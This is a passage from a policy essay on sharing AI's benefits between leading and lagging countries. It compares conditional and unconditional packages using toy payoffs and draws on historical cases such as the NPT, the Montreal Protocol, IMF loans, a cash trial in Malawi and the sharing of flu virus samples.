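Unconditional sharing improves safety most directly through help with defence, because that help does not depend on anyone's gratitude or restraint. If doctors in R detect an epidemic a week earlier, it is less likely to reach L. If L spends 2 to provide R with an early-warning system that prevents losses of 5 in L, L gains 3 by giving it away. Withholding the system until R signed a treaty would endanger L's people in the meantime.

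Justen makes a similar point about counter-terrorism, since a biological attack abroad could spread to the United States even if the attackers had a different target. L also benefits when R fixes its software, because criminals can use poorly protected computers in one country to attack hospitals in another.

This assumes that the tools help defenders more than attackers. A system that recognises unusual illnesses in hospital records probably helps defenders more. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them, depending on who finds them first. L could send R the repairs, or let a few trusted R organisations use the model, instead of releasing it to everyone. The US government gave American defenders of critical infrastructure priority when it began to restore access to Mythos, and it could do the same for foreign hospitals and power companies.

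However, better defences in R do little to reduce the danger from L's own laboratories. If L trains a system it cannot control, R's disease surveillance is unlikely to protect anyone.

### Money, access, compute and open weights

No form of sharing is best for every route, and the forms that give recipients the most independence also give the supplier the least control.

| Form of sharing | Main safety benefit | Main danger |
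|---|---|---|
| Money | Makes losing a race less costly | A rival can spend it on chips and engineers |
| Monitored access to models | Reduces the need for a national programme; helps defenders | Users may hide misuse; fear of being cut off may revive the national programme |
| Compute | Runs medical, scientific and defensive systems | Recipients can train dangerous models and catch up with the leader |
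| Open model weights | Remove the fear of being cut off | Anyone can copy them and remove their safeguards |

Money contains no dangerous knowledge, so it is the safest thing to give a country without an AI programme. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with similarly low-risk help, such as funding for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals. Giving money to a serious rival is more dangerous, though a rival is also the only recipient that money could make less tempted to race.

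Monitored access is unconditional in that R does not have to change its laws or sign anything, but L can still refuse dangerous requests. Of the four forms, it gives L the best chance of noticing and stopping misuse. L could also limit how many copies run at once, as Justen suggests, which would let a clinic use the model while making a large cyberattack harder. But because L might withdraw access at any moment, this form is less likely to persuade R to give up its own plans.

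Compute is the riskiest benefit to share with a capable rival, because it is what a frontier programme needs most. Sharing time on machines that L controls is safer than shipping chips, and L can restrict those machines to running existing models. That restriction is imperfect, because AI systems now help with AI research. A rival with enough compute to run thousands of copies of a good model could use them to design a better one.

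Open weights offer the greatest independence, but the supplier cannot undo a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms offer little protection. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

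How much danger an open release adds depends on what people can already download. If a Chinese company has published an equally capable model, an American release gives terrorists little they didn't already have, though it may not help hospitals much either. The added danger is greatest when the released model is well ahead of every other open model.

In theory, openness could also end the race. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its research findings at once, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing weights does much less, because companies usually keep their training data and code to themselves. In practice, releases also come after a delay, during which the developer keeps its lead. Gan's calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings while keeping their own secret.

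Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to decide how openly to release each model based on evidence that it is safe. L could do this by publishing weights for older or narrower models and offering monitored access to its newest ones. A model that reads X-rays, for example, would help a clinic but would be little use to anyone planning an attack.

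## What happened when other benefits were tied to restraint

Governments tied benefits to restraint long before AI, so we can compare invented payoffs with what happened in real cases. Governments have supplied reactors in return for inspections, paid for new refrigerator factories, lent money in return for lower tariffs and bargained over samples of flu virus. Researchers in Malawi compared similar payments with and without a condition. None of these cases closely resembles AI benefit sharing. In most of them, several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much the condition itself achieved.

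### Reactors in return for inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and is the usual model for bargains over dangerous technology, including the one proposed in O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals, though Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

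In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb.

It is much less clear that the offer of peaceful technology caused this restraint. Many countries joined the treaty because an ally protected them, or because they feared their neighbours' bombs more than they wanted their own. For the first two decades, access to this technology was also a weak reason to join, since a country could stay out and still buy reactors if it allowed inspections of what it bought. Brazil did not join until 1998, but in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell it up to eight reactors, along with the means to enrich uranium and extract plutonium.

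Peaceful nuclear technology could even help a weapons programme. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have sought more civil help, so these correlations could overstate the danger. But they give little sign that sharing reactors reduced the demand for weapons.

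In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which wrote export rules without the importers. In 1992 the group began to require buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. After that, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy things that most outsiders could not. But suppliers became reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology even to members that complied with the treaty, and these members complained that the exporters were rewriting Article IV by themselves.

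The group exempted India from the 1992 rule in 2008. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test again. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, supported the exemption, partly because it would bring more reactors under inspection. Many developing countries objected that India had refused the bargain for 38 years and received the benefit anyway. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it.

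Threats to withdraw support may have restrained more countries than offers of reactors did. In the mid-1970s, the United States held up finance for a South Korean power reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk, until Seoul cancelled its order for a French reprocessing plant. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that after Washington made such threats credible, countries that depended on it rarely started weapons programmes. The countries that did start them, such as Iran and North Korea, had little American support to lose. Counting only the countries that were sanctioned makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out governments that gave in to the threat.

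Iran's case also involved a broken promise by the other side. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors had found it. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme in return for relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to exceed them as the sanctions tightened.

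Members of the NPT still disagree about all three parts of its bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that their May 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, as the previous two had over other regional disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, described continuing divisions over all three parts.

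AI chips resemble reactors because the same equipment can serve a hospital or a dangerous project. If L wants to use chips to persuade states to accept inspections, it has to make inspections a condition of supply from the start, not after 22 years. If it later exempts a large market that refused, other countries will learn that they can refuse inspections and still get chips. Chips are less like alliances, because South Korea could not easily replace American troops, whereas a country that loses American chips may be able to buy Chinese ones.

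### A trade ban and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut and later end their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from non-members. A non-member was exempt from these bans if it showed that it kept to the same limits, so a country that could not sign the treaty could still keep its trade. Taiwan might be in that position under an AI treaty.

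India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and that substitutes would cost too much. In 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. The Fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. They hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and neither they nor the developed countries can outvote the other group.

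The treaty also places conditions on rich countries. Article 5(5) says that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits, and their success in doing so, will depend on whether rich countries deliver the promised money and technology. If a country has taken every practicable step and still cannot comply because the help fell short, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. Other members may not then begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. This stops rich members from withholding the money and then penalising the country for missing its target, though the country still has a duty to comply.

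By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined, a first for any UN treaty. The Fund has received more than $4 billion, and members have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. Developing countries stopped making CFCs for almost all uses by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state by about 2066, and earlier elsewhere.

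In the example, a fund like this would pay R the 6 it loses by complying. R would end at 10 if it joined, whereas a trade ban might leave it with 7 if it refused. By those payoffs, R faces a threat, since joining gains it nothing and refusing costs it 3. But L's side pays for what it demands, R helps run the fund, and R's people get fewer skin cancers. Compensation also makes cheating less tempting if the fund stops paying cheats. If R also received the package of 9, it would risk losing 15 by cheating to save 6, so a 40% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, instead of the 67% needed without compensation.

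The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade ban much of the credit for bringing countries in, because the threat was so effective that members hardly had to carry it out. But India and China joined only after the Fund existed, so the ban alone probably wasn't enough for them, although it had barely taken effect by then.

In 1999 the Fund also agreed to give China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC factories, in annual instalments that depended on verified cuts. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, members restricted its exports and helped to arrange outside finance, and Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000. Indian manufacturers, however, complained that foreign companies asked prohibitive prices for the know-how to make one of the main substitutes for CFCs.

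Payments for restraint can encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. Under a separate UN climate scheme, companies earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism* (Schneider, 2011) found that two plants generated more of the by-product when they could earn credits for destroying it. It is therefore quite realistic to worry, as Justen does, that states might speed up their AI programmes so that they can be paid for restraint.

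The ozone problem was also easier than AI safety is likely to be. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they developed substitutes quickly. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country did the same. Monitoring stations far from the source can also detect banned emissions. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement. A secret AI training run emits nothing that such stations could measure.

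### Loans in return for reform

In 1980 the World Bank began to make structural adjustment loans, which required governments to change their economic policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached similar conditions to its emergency loans to countries short of foreign currency. Borrowers had to cut budget deficits, devalue their currencies, lower tariffs or sell state companies. The lenders usually paid in instalments, so they could stop if a government did not make the changes.

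In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, Dollar and Svensson (2000) studied 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank, relying on the Bank's own evaluation department to judge whether each had succeeded. Roughly a third had failed. A few political facts predicted the result correctly about three-quarters of the time. Programmes were more likely to succeed under elected governments and less likely under governments that had held power for a long time.

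Dollar and Svensson found that nothing under the Bank's control made a detectable difference, including the size of the loan, the number of conditions, and the time staff spent on preparation and supervision. Failed programmes had received more supervision, but mainly because staff pay more attention to programmes in trouble. Once Dollar and Svensson allowed for this, the connection between supervision and failure disappeared.

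Every loan in the study had conditions, so the study cannot show how the same governments would have behaved without them. It suggests that more money or a longer list of conditions will not make an unwilling government reform. Dollar and Svensson advise lenders to look for governments that already want to reform.

Lenders also tended to pay whether or not governments carried out reforms, according to Svensson's *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done about It?* (2003). The economist Paul Collier observed that Kenya sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years. Lending officials had budgets to spend, and cutting off a poor country could hurt its people and make it default on earlier loans. Svensson suggests promising one sum to a group of countries and dividing it afterwards according to how much each has reformed. A donor could then refuse one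 country and still spend the money on another.

*What Did Structural Adjustment Adjust?* (Easterly, 2005) looked at the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999. None of them both achieved reasonable growth and got rid of all the worst distortions in its economic policy.

Many borrowers resented the terms. A famous photograph from January 1998 shows the head of the IMF, Michel Camdessus, standing with folded arms over President Suharto of Indonesia, who is signing an agreement. Many Asians saw it as a picture of national humiliation. In December 2005, Brazil announced that it would repay the IMF about $15.5 billion early, and Argentina announced that it would repay about $9.8 billion. Argentina's president presented the decision as a way to regain independence. The IMF came to think it had demanded too much, and in 2009 it stopped using structural reforms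 as formal conditions for each payment.

A safety condition on AI could work less well than the conditions on these loans. Governments resisted reforms that lenders believed would help the borrower, and a training limit mainly protects people outside the country that accepts it. But an inspector can count chips more easily than a lender can tell whether a ministry has really given up controlling the price of maize. L would still have to stop paying a friendly government that broke its word, which the World Bank seldom did.

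### Cash with and without a condition

Studies of lending cannot separate the effect of a condition from the effect of the money. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) separated them in a randomised trial in the Zomba district of Malawi. The trial covered girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who had never married, in 176 small areas. In some areas, girls who were in school and their families received about $10 a month for two years if the girl attended at least 80% of the time. In others, they received similar amounts whether or not the girl attended. A comparison group received nothing.

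| After two years | No payment | Conditional payment | Unconditional payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| School terms enrolled, out of six | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Had ever been pregnant | 25% | No significant change | 18% |
| Had ever married | 18% | No significant change | 10% |

The condition improved schooling, as its designers intended. Unconditional payments had only 43% as much effect on enrolment, and girls in the conditional group did better in a test of English reading. But unconditional payments reduced pregnancy by 27% and marriage by 44%. The groups differed on these outcomes because girls who dropped out of school kept their payments only in the unconditional group, where they were less likely to marry or become pregnant.

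The schools' reports showed higher enrolment with conditional payments than with unconditional ones, but when the researchers relied on the girls' own reports, the unconditional payments seemed to work at least as well. An AI agreement that relied on governments' own reports could mislead its members in the same way.

*Income Shocks and Adolescent Mental Health* (Baird, de Hoop and Özler, 2013) found that unconditional payments in the same trial made girls 38% less likely to suffer psychological distress, compared with 17% for conditional ones. Among girls paid conditionally, the benefit shrank as the payment to their parents grew, perhaps because a girl has more to worry about when her family's income depends on her attendance. In a follow-up, Baird, McIntosh and Özler found that the effects of unconditional payments on pregnancy and marriage had faded within about two years of the last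 payment.

Unlike a 15-year-old deciding whether to stay in school, a state can play one donor against another, and it can endanger others by failing to meet a condition. But conditions on states would probably have one result in common with conditions on girls and households, which is that whoever fails to meet them loses the benefit, and they may be the people who need it most. Patients in R who lost L's diagnostic system would be like the girls who dropped out, except that their government would have made the decision.

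### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Poor countries have more to bargain with in vaccine research. Manufacturers need recent samples of a flu virus to make a vaccine that matches it, and new strains often appear in poor countries. For decades, countries sent samples without charge to laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu at the end of 2006, after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) describes Indonesia's complaint that developing countries gave samples away, companies in rich countries patented the resulting products, and the developing countries could not afford them. Vaccine was also scarce. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* quotes an estimate in the *Lancet* that the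 world would need 6.2 billion doses in a pandemic and could make only 500 million.

CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* reports that Indonesia wanted a guaranteed share in the benefits. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said there would be no samples "without a change in the rules", according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*. Critics thought this reckless. Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* complained that Indonesia had shared samples from only two of the more than 135 people known to have caught the virus, 110 of whom had died.

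When the United States needed samples from a poorer country, its delegation told WHO's members that all countries had a duty to share them "without preconditions". But *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how rich countries resisted any binding obligation to supply vaccines in return for samples.

Fidler thinks Indonesia had a plausible legal case at first, because no treaty in force clearly obliged it to share bird flu samples. Its appeal to the Convention on Biological Diversity was weaker, because the convention protects countries from companies that profit from plants and other resources that local people have looked after, and the bird flu virus was not such a resource.

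In the short run, the refusal achieved little. In March 2007, the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine production, but the standoff continued. That May, WHO's members passed a resolution that promised fairer sharing and left the details for later. They were still arguing over those details in 2009, when H1N1 swine flu began to spread. Countries shared their samples without any promise of vaccine in return, which suited the rich countries.

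Countries finally reached an agreement in 2011, WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Manufacturers outside WHO's network must sign a binding contract to get samples from it. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that a vaccine maker typically promises to give WHO at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or to reserve that much at an affordable price. WHO will give priority to developing countries according to risk and need. The framework therefore places its condition on companies, so patients do not lose their vaccine if their government withholds a sample.

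Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, who all work for WHO, report the results after 15 years in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (2026). Contracts with 17 manufacturers should give WHO about 11% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine, which in the best case would be 940 million doses in the first year. Manufacturers have also paid more than $350 million towards preparations in 86 countries. Of the 48 countries that received help with regulating medicines, 47 licensed at least one Covid vaccine.

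No flu pandemic has tested the contracts yet, so the doses are still only promises. Rawlings and colleagues warn that the contracts are subject to national export laws, and note that rich countries restricted vaccine exports during the Covid pandemic. The framework did not cover Covid. A year after Covid vaccines became available, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, while rich countries had been able to vaccinate 70%.

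The framework has gaps even for flu. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review, points out that the framework does not count genetic sequences as samples, so a company that can work from a published sequence may not need to sign a contract. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts that WHO has as much bargaining power as developing countries had hoped.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

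WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 that would extend this kind of bargain to other diseases. Article 12, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), puts access to samples and sequences "on an equal footing" with the benefits that come from them. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO. It would donate at least 10% of its output, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. All parts of the system would start at the same time, so neither side would have to act first and trust the other to follow.

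The members left the details to an annex, which they have still not finished. The agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). In May 2026, they extended their deadline by a year. After the November round of talks, they said they still aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

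Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals. African countries want the countries that provide samples and data to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different terms for different users. Both plans include binding contracts, but the EU and other rich countries fear that imposing full obligations from the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to other sources.

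The dispute is partly about whether sharing should be a bargain. In September, the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, criticised what he called a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Zampetti also warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Delegates gave a calmer account elsewhere, seeing some convergence despite the lack of consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

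At the November talks, Indonesia's group said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, and Algeria, speaking mainly for African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Poor countries therefore prefer conditional sharing in this case, because they set the condition and do not trust rich countries to share vaccines without one.

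Countries that threaten to withhold samples may have less leverage than they think. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that the threat is unreliable because companies can often get the same pathogen from another country. Love would instead impose the duty to share when companies seek approval to sell their products, a step they cannot avoid. Pakistan replied to a similar argument in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably. But companies care most about approval in rich countries, so under Love's plan poor countries would again depend on rich governments to enforce the duty.

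Poor countries have even less to withhold in AI. Developers have already copied much of the text they need, and they can move data labelling from one country to another. Large markets and some minerals are harder to replace, so Love's idea could suit AI better than Indonesia's tactic. A large country such as India, or a group of smaller ones, could require companies to share benefits before selling AI services there. More than 80 states have already drafted contracts together in the pandemic talks. But Wiaterek and Snoeij find that benefit sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. They also cite space exploration, in which poorer countries remain far behind despite the UN's call for it to benefit all humankind.

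### When conditions change behaviour

The five cases differ in how easily the other side could get the benefit elsewhere, who could detect a breach, and what the consequences of a breach were.

| Case | Could the other side get the benefit elsewhere? | Who could see a breach? | What happened after a breach or refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes, even outside the treaty, until 1992 | Inspectors, mainly at declared sites | Sanctions for Iran; an exemption for India |
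| Ozone | Hardly | Anyone measuring the air, as well as inspectors | Export limits, with help to comply |
| Adjustment loans | Seldom | The lender, with difficulty | The lender often paid anyway |
| Cash in Malawi | No | Schools | Payments stopped |
| Virus samples | Often | Hard to trace, especially for sequences | No pandemic has tested the contracts |

Conditions changed behaviour most clearly in Malawi and under the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, the recipient couldn't get the benefit elsewhere, someone independent could check what it did, and breaking the terms had consequences. The loans usually lacked such consequences. Inspection matters because violations can be hidden. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining a convention that banned them but provided for no inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, not the convention's members, exposed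 the programme.

Governments' own wishes seem to matter more than the size of the reward. Adjustment loans mostly succeeded where governments wanted to reform, and the nuclear treaty stopped few governments that were determined to have a bomb. Conditions probably work best on governments that are undecided, or that would comply if someone else paid. For AI, that would include a country that is content to use models built by others and would lose little by admitting inspectors, but not one set on building its own frontier systems.

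These cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The Montreal Protocol is the only clear success among the agreements between states, and it had cheap substitutes as well as good terms. But its treatment of recipients would be fairly easy to copy. An AI treaty could hold off penalties when promised help does not arrive, and give recipients half the votes on how to spend the money. Under the Protocol, a country's obligations also stay in place while members decide how to respond to missing help. The 2015 deal with Iran instead allowed Iran to treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments, in whole or in part. A year after the United States left the deal, Iran invoked this provision and began to exceed the deal's limits.

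## Combining an unconditional share with conditional benefits

A fund like the Montreal Protocol's would cover R's cost of admitting inspectors, but it would not settle a debt that L already owed R. L could do both with a two-part package. An unconditional floor would settle the debt, and R would receive it whatever it decided about safety. R would also receive a conditional tier as compensation for its restraint, but only if it met the safety condition.

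### How large each part has to be

R gets the floor whether it complies or refuses, so only the tier can change its choice. Complying lowers R's payoff by 6, so the tier has to be worth at least 6, which leaves at most 3 of a package of 9 for the floor. With a floor of 2, R would end up with 13 by complying and 12 by refusing. With a floor of 4, it would still end up with 13 by complying but would get 14 by refusing, so it would take the floor and turn the inspectors away.

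If L owes R 5, the package has to be worth at least 11, with 5 for the debt and 6 for the restraint. R then ends with 10 + 5 + 6 − 6 = 15, which is the 10 it gets from ordinary trade plus the 5 L owed it. R would also have 15 if it refused, so L is no longer using what it owes R to bargain, as it did in case C.

If a rival supplier offers 4 to R for refusing, the conditional tier must rise to 10, which brings the whole package to 15. L still owes 5, because the rival's offer only affects how much R needs in return for restraint.

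These are the smallest packages that R would accept, and they may not be fair. With a package of 11, R gains nothing from its restraint, while L gets safety that it values at 40. R might also take the tier and cheat. A tier of 6 deters R from cheating only if inspectors are certain to detect it. If they detect two-thirds of cheating, the tier has to be worth 9.

| Situation | Floor | Smallest tier | Whole package | R complies | R refuses |
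|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L owes R 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| L owes R 5 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| L owes R 5, and inspectors catch two-thirds of cheating | 5 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| L owes R 5, and a rival offers R 4 for refusing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 19 |

L can also save money by making the condition less of a burden on R. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that investment in safety helps emerging economies to innovate and develop. If complying gave R more reliable AI systems worth 2 to it, R's net cost would fall from 6 to 4. A package of 9 would then cover both the debt of 5 and the restraint.

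Separating the two parts also helps because a purely conditional scheme sends most of the money to countries with chips. Suppose L owes a poor country 5, and that country would lose only 1 by promising not to host researchers who leave a treaty state. It should get 6, 5 of it unconditionally, so it does not have to become dangerous to be paid. A rich chip importer to which L owes nothing might lose 12 under a training cap, so it would need a conditional tier of 12 and no unconditional floor.

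### If R ought to comply anyway

Suppose the condition only requires R to stop endangering other people, which R ought to do even without payment. Then L doesn't owe R compensation for complying. If R complied without a tier, it would end at 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, and it could not fairly demand that L make up the 6.

But it would still have 15 if it refused, so a government that cared only about its own payoff would need the same tier as before. L might decide to offer it, just as governments sometimes pay people to hand in illegal guns. The tier would then be an inducement rather than compensation, and R would have no claim to a generous one.

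In practice, a condition is likely to mix things R already ought to do with things it may refuse. Suppose that 2 of the 6 is the cost of testing dangerous models, which R ought to do anyway, and 4 is the loss from giving up safe projects that exceed a training cap. Fairness requires L to pay R at least 4. To get R's agreement, L must either add the other 2 or apply legitimate pressure, such as refusing to sell chips for untested models. L should not deduct the 2 from the floor, because R's failure to meet one duty does not normally cancel L's debt. The exception is a debt for imposed risk, which shrinks if R imposes risks on L too.

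### Who pays

Different countries can pay for the floor and the tier. Who owes the floor depends on why R has a claim to it. Leading states owe compensation for the risks they impose, for example, while every rich country has a duty to relieve poverty. The tier buys safety for everyone, so other rich countries should contribute to it. If R's compliance is worth 40 to L and 20 to the other rich countries together, L could pay 4 of the tier's 6 and they could pay 2. If L also owes R a debt of 5, it would pay 9 in all.

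O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from frontier AI to contribute, but warns that arms control bodies have persistently struggled to get funding. The simplest source that Dennis and colleagues consider is a tax on AI profits to pay for more foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This seems better suited to funding an unconditional floor, because once the fund owned the shares, it would not need a parliament to approve money every year. Its income would also tend to grow with AI companies, and so perhaps with the number of jobs AI disrupted.

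Another possible source is a token tax, a tax on the use of AI models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens. *Position* (2026) argues for such taxes but warns that the countries where the chips are could set the rates, and that other countries would fall behind unless the system benefited them too. If the United States taxed answers that a data centre in Virginia produced for users in Nairobi, Kenyans might pay part of the tax while their government received none of it. A fixed share of the revenue could go to the floor.

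By contrast, someone must be able to stop the money for the tier if R cheats. Some of it should still arrive early, because a government with large debts may be unable to hire inspectors or replace equipment now if it won't be paid for five years. Donors could cover these expenses directly and hold the rest in escrow.

### What could go in each part

The fullest recent plan for sharing AI's benefits while limiting its dangers is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

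"Conditions of safety" could mean safeguards on the technology or demands on the recipient's government, and the difference decides which part of the package a benefit belongs in. A medical model that refuses to help design a virus can be part of the floor, because R does not have to sign anything to use it. A computing centre that R gets only if it caps its training runs belongs in the tier. Here is one way to divide the three pillars between the parts:

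| Pillar | Unconditional floor | Conditional tier |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Cash; internet and electricity networks | Payments for the cost of restraint |
| Technology transfer | Narrow tools for health, farming and schools; training; local-language data | Large amounts of compute; newer general models |
| Non-proliferation | Safeguards built into shared models | Inspections and limits on training |

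Most of the floor can come from the low-risk help that Dennis and colleagues want to start immediately, such as digital infrastructure and narrow applications for development. They suggest that donors could encourage such applications with prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Early projects can also build trust for more ambitious agreements. L could provide the floor while negotiators were still working out the tier, and R could see whether L keeps its word.

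Several other proposals would fit in the floor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, that would offer small, efficient models and multilingual datasets as public goods. It cites Nigeria's open multilingual model, N-ATLAS, as an example. It also suggests patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on easier terms. Tools that protect everyone belong in the floor too. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

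*The Missing Institution*, by Yelizarova, argues for a global cash dividend that would share concentrated AI wealth. One advantage of paying individuals is that the payments need not depend on what their government decides about a treaty. Cash may also become more important as AI improves. The Windfall Trust, where Yelizarova is a founding researcher, argues that if AI can soon do nearly all economically relevant work, poorer countries will need specially built tools less, and access to AI and a share of the wealth more. Someone would still have to direct AI towards the problems of people who cannot pay much.

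The floor is hardly unconditional if L can switch it off once R depends on it. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) advises the G7 countries to guarantee access to critical AI technology through shared public infrastructure, binding access rights and continuity clauses. It also recommends public funding for lighter, open models for fields such as health and education. A ministry that runs a small open model on its own computers can keep using it without a guarantee from L.

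The conditional tier should consist of things that R wants, that L can stop supplying, and that nobody in R needs to survive. Extra cloud computing and early access to new models are good candidates. Ho and colleagues describe an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could supply both the unconditional share and the conditional benefits. It would distribute suitable AI systems to people the market serves badly, and it could also offer membership as a reward for joining a safety regime. Without separate rules for these two functions, officials might also use the help for underserved people as a reward.

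Suppliers and recipients of compute need a forum where they can settle the terms. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20 group of large economies, recommended a G20 agreement on compute governance to reduce unilateral decisions. The Oxford initiative returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union, so it has more recipients among its members than the G7 does, but most poor countries have no seat of their own.

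Benefits can also move from the conditional tier to the unconditional floor as they age. Once anyone can download a model as good as the one L was offering, withholding it from R no longer protects anybody. L would then have to add something newer to the tier, or R would have less reason to keep complying.

### Six tests for a condition

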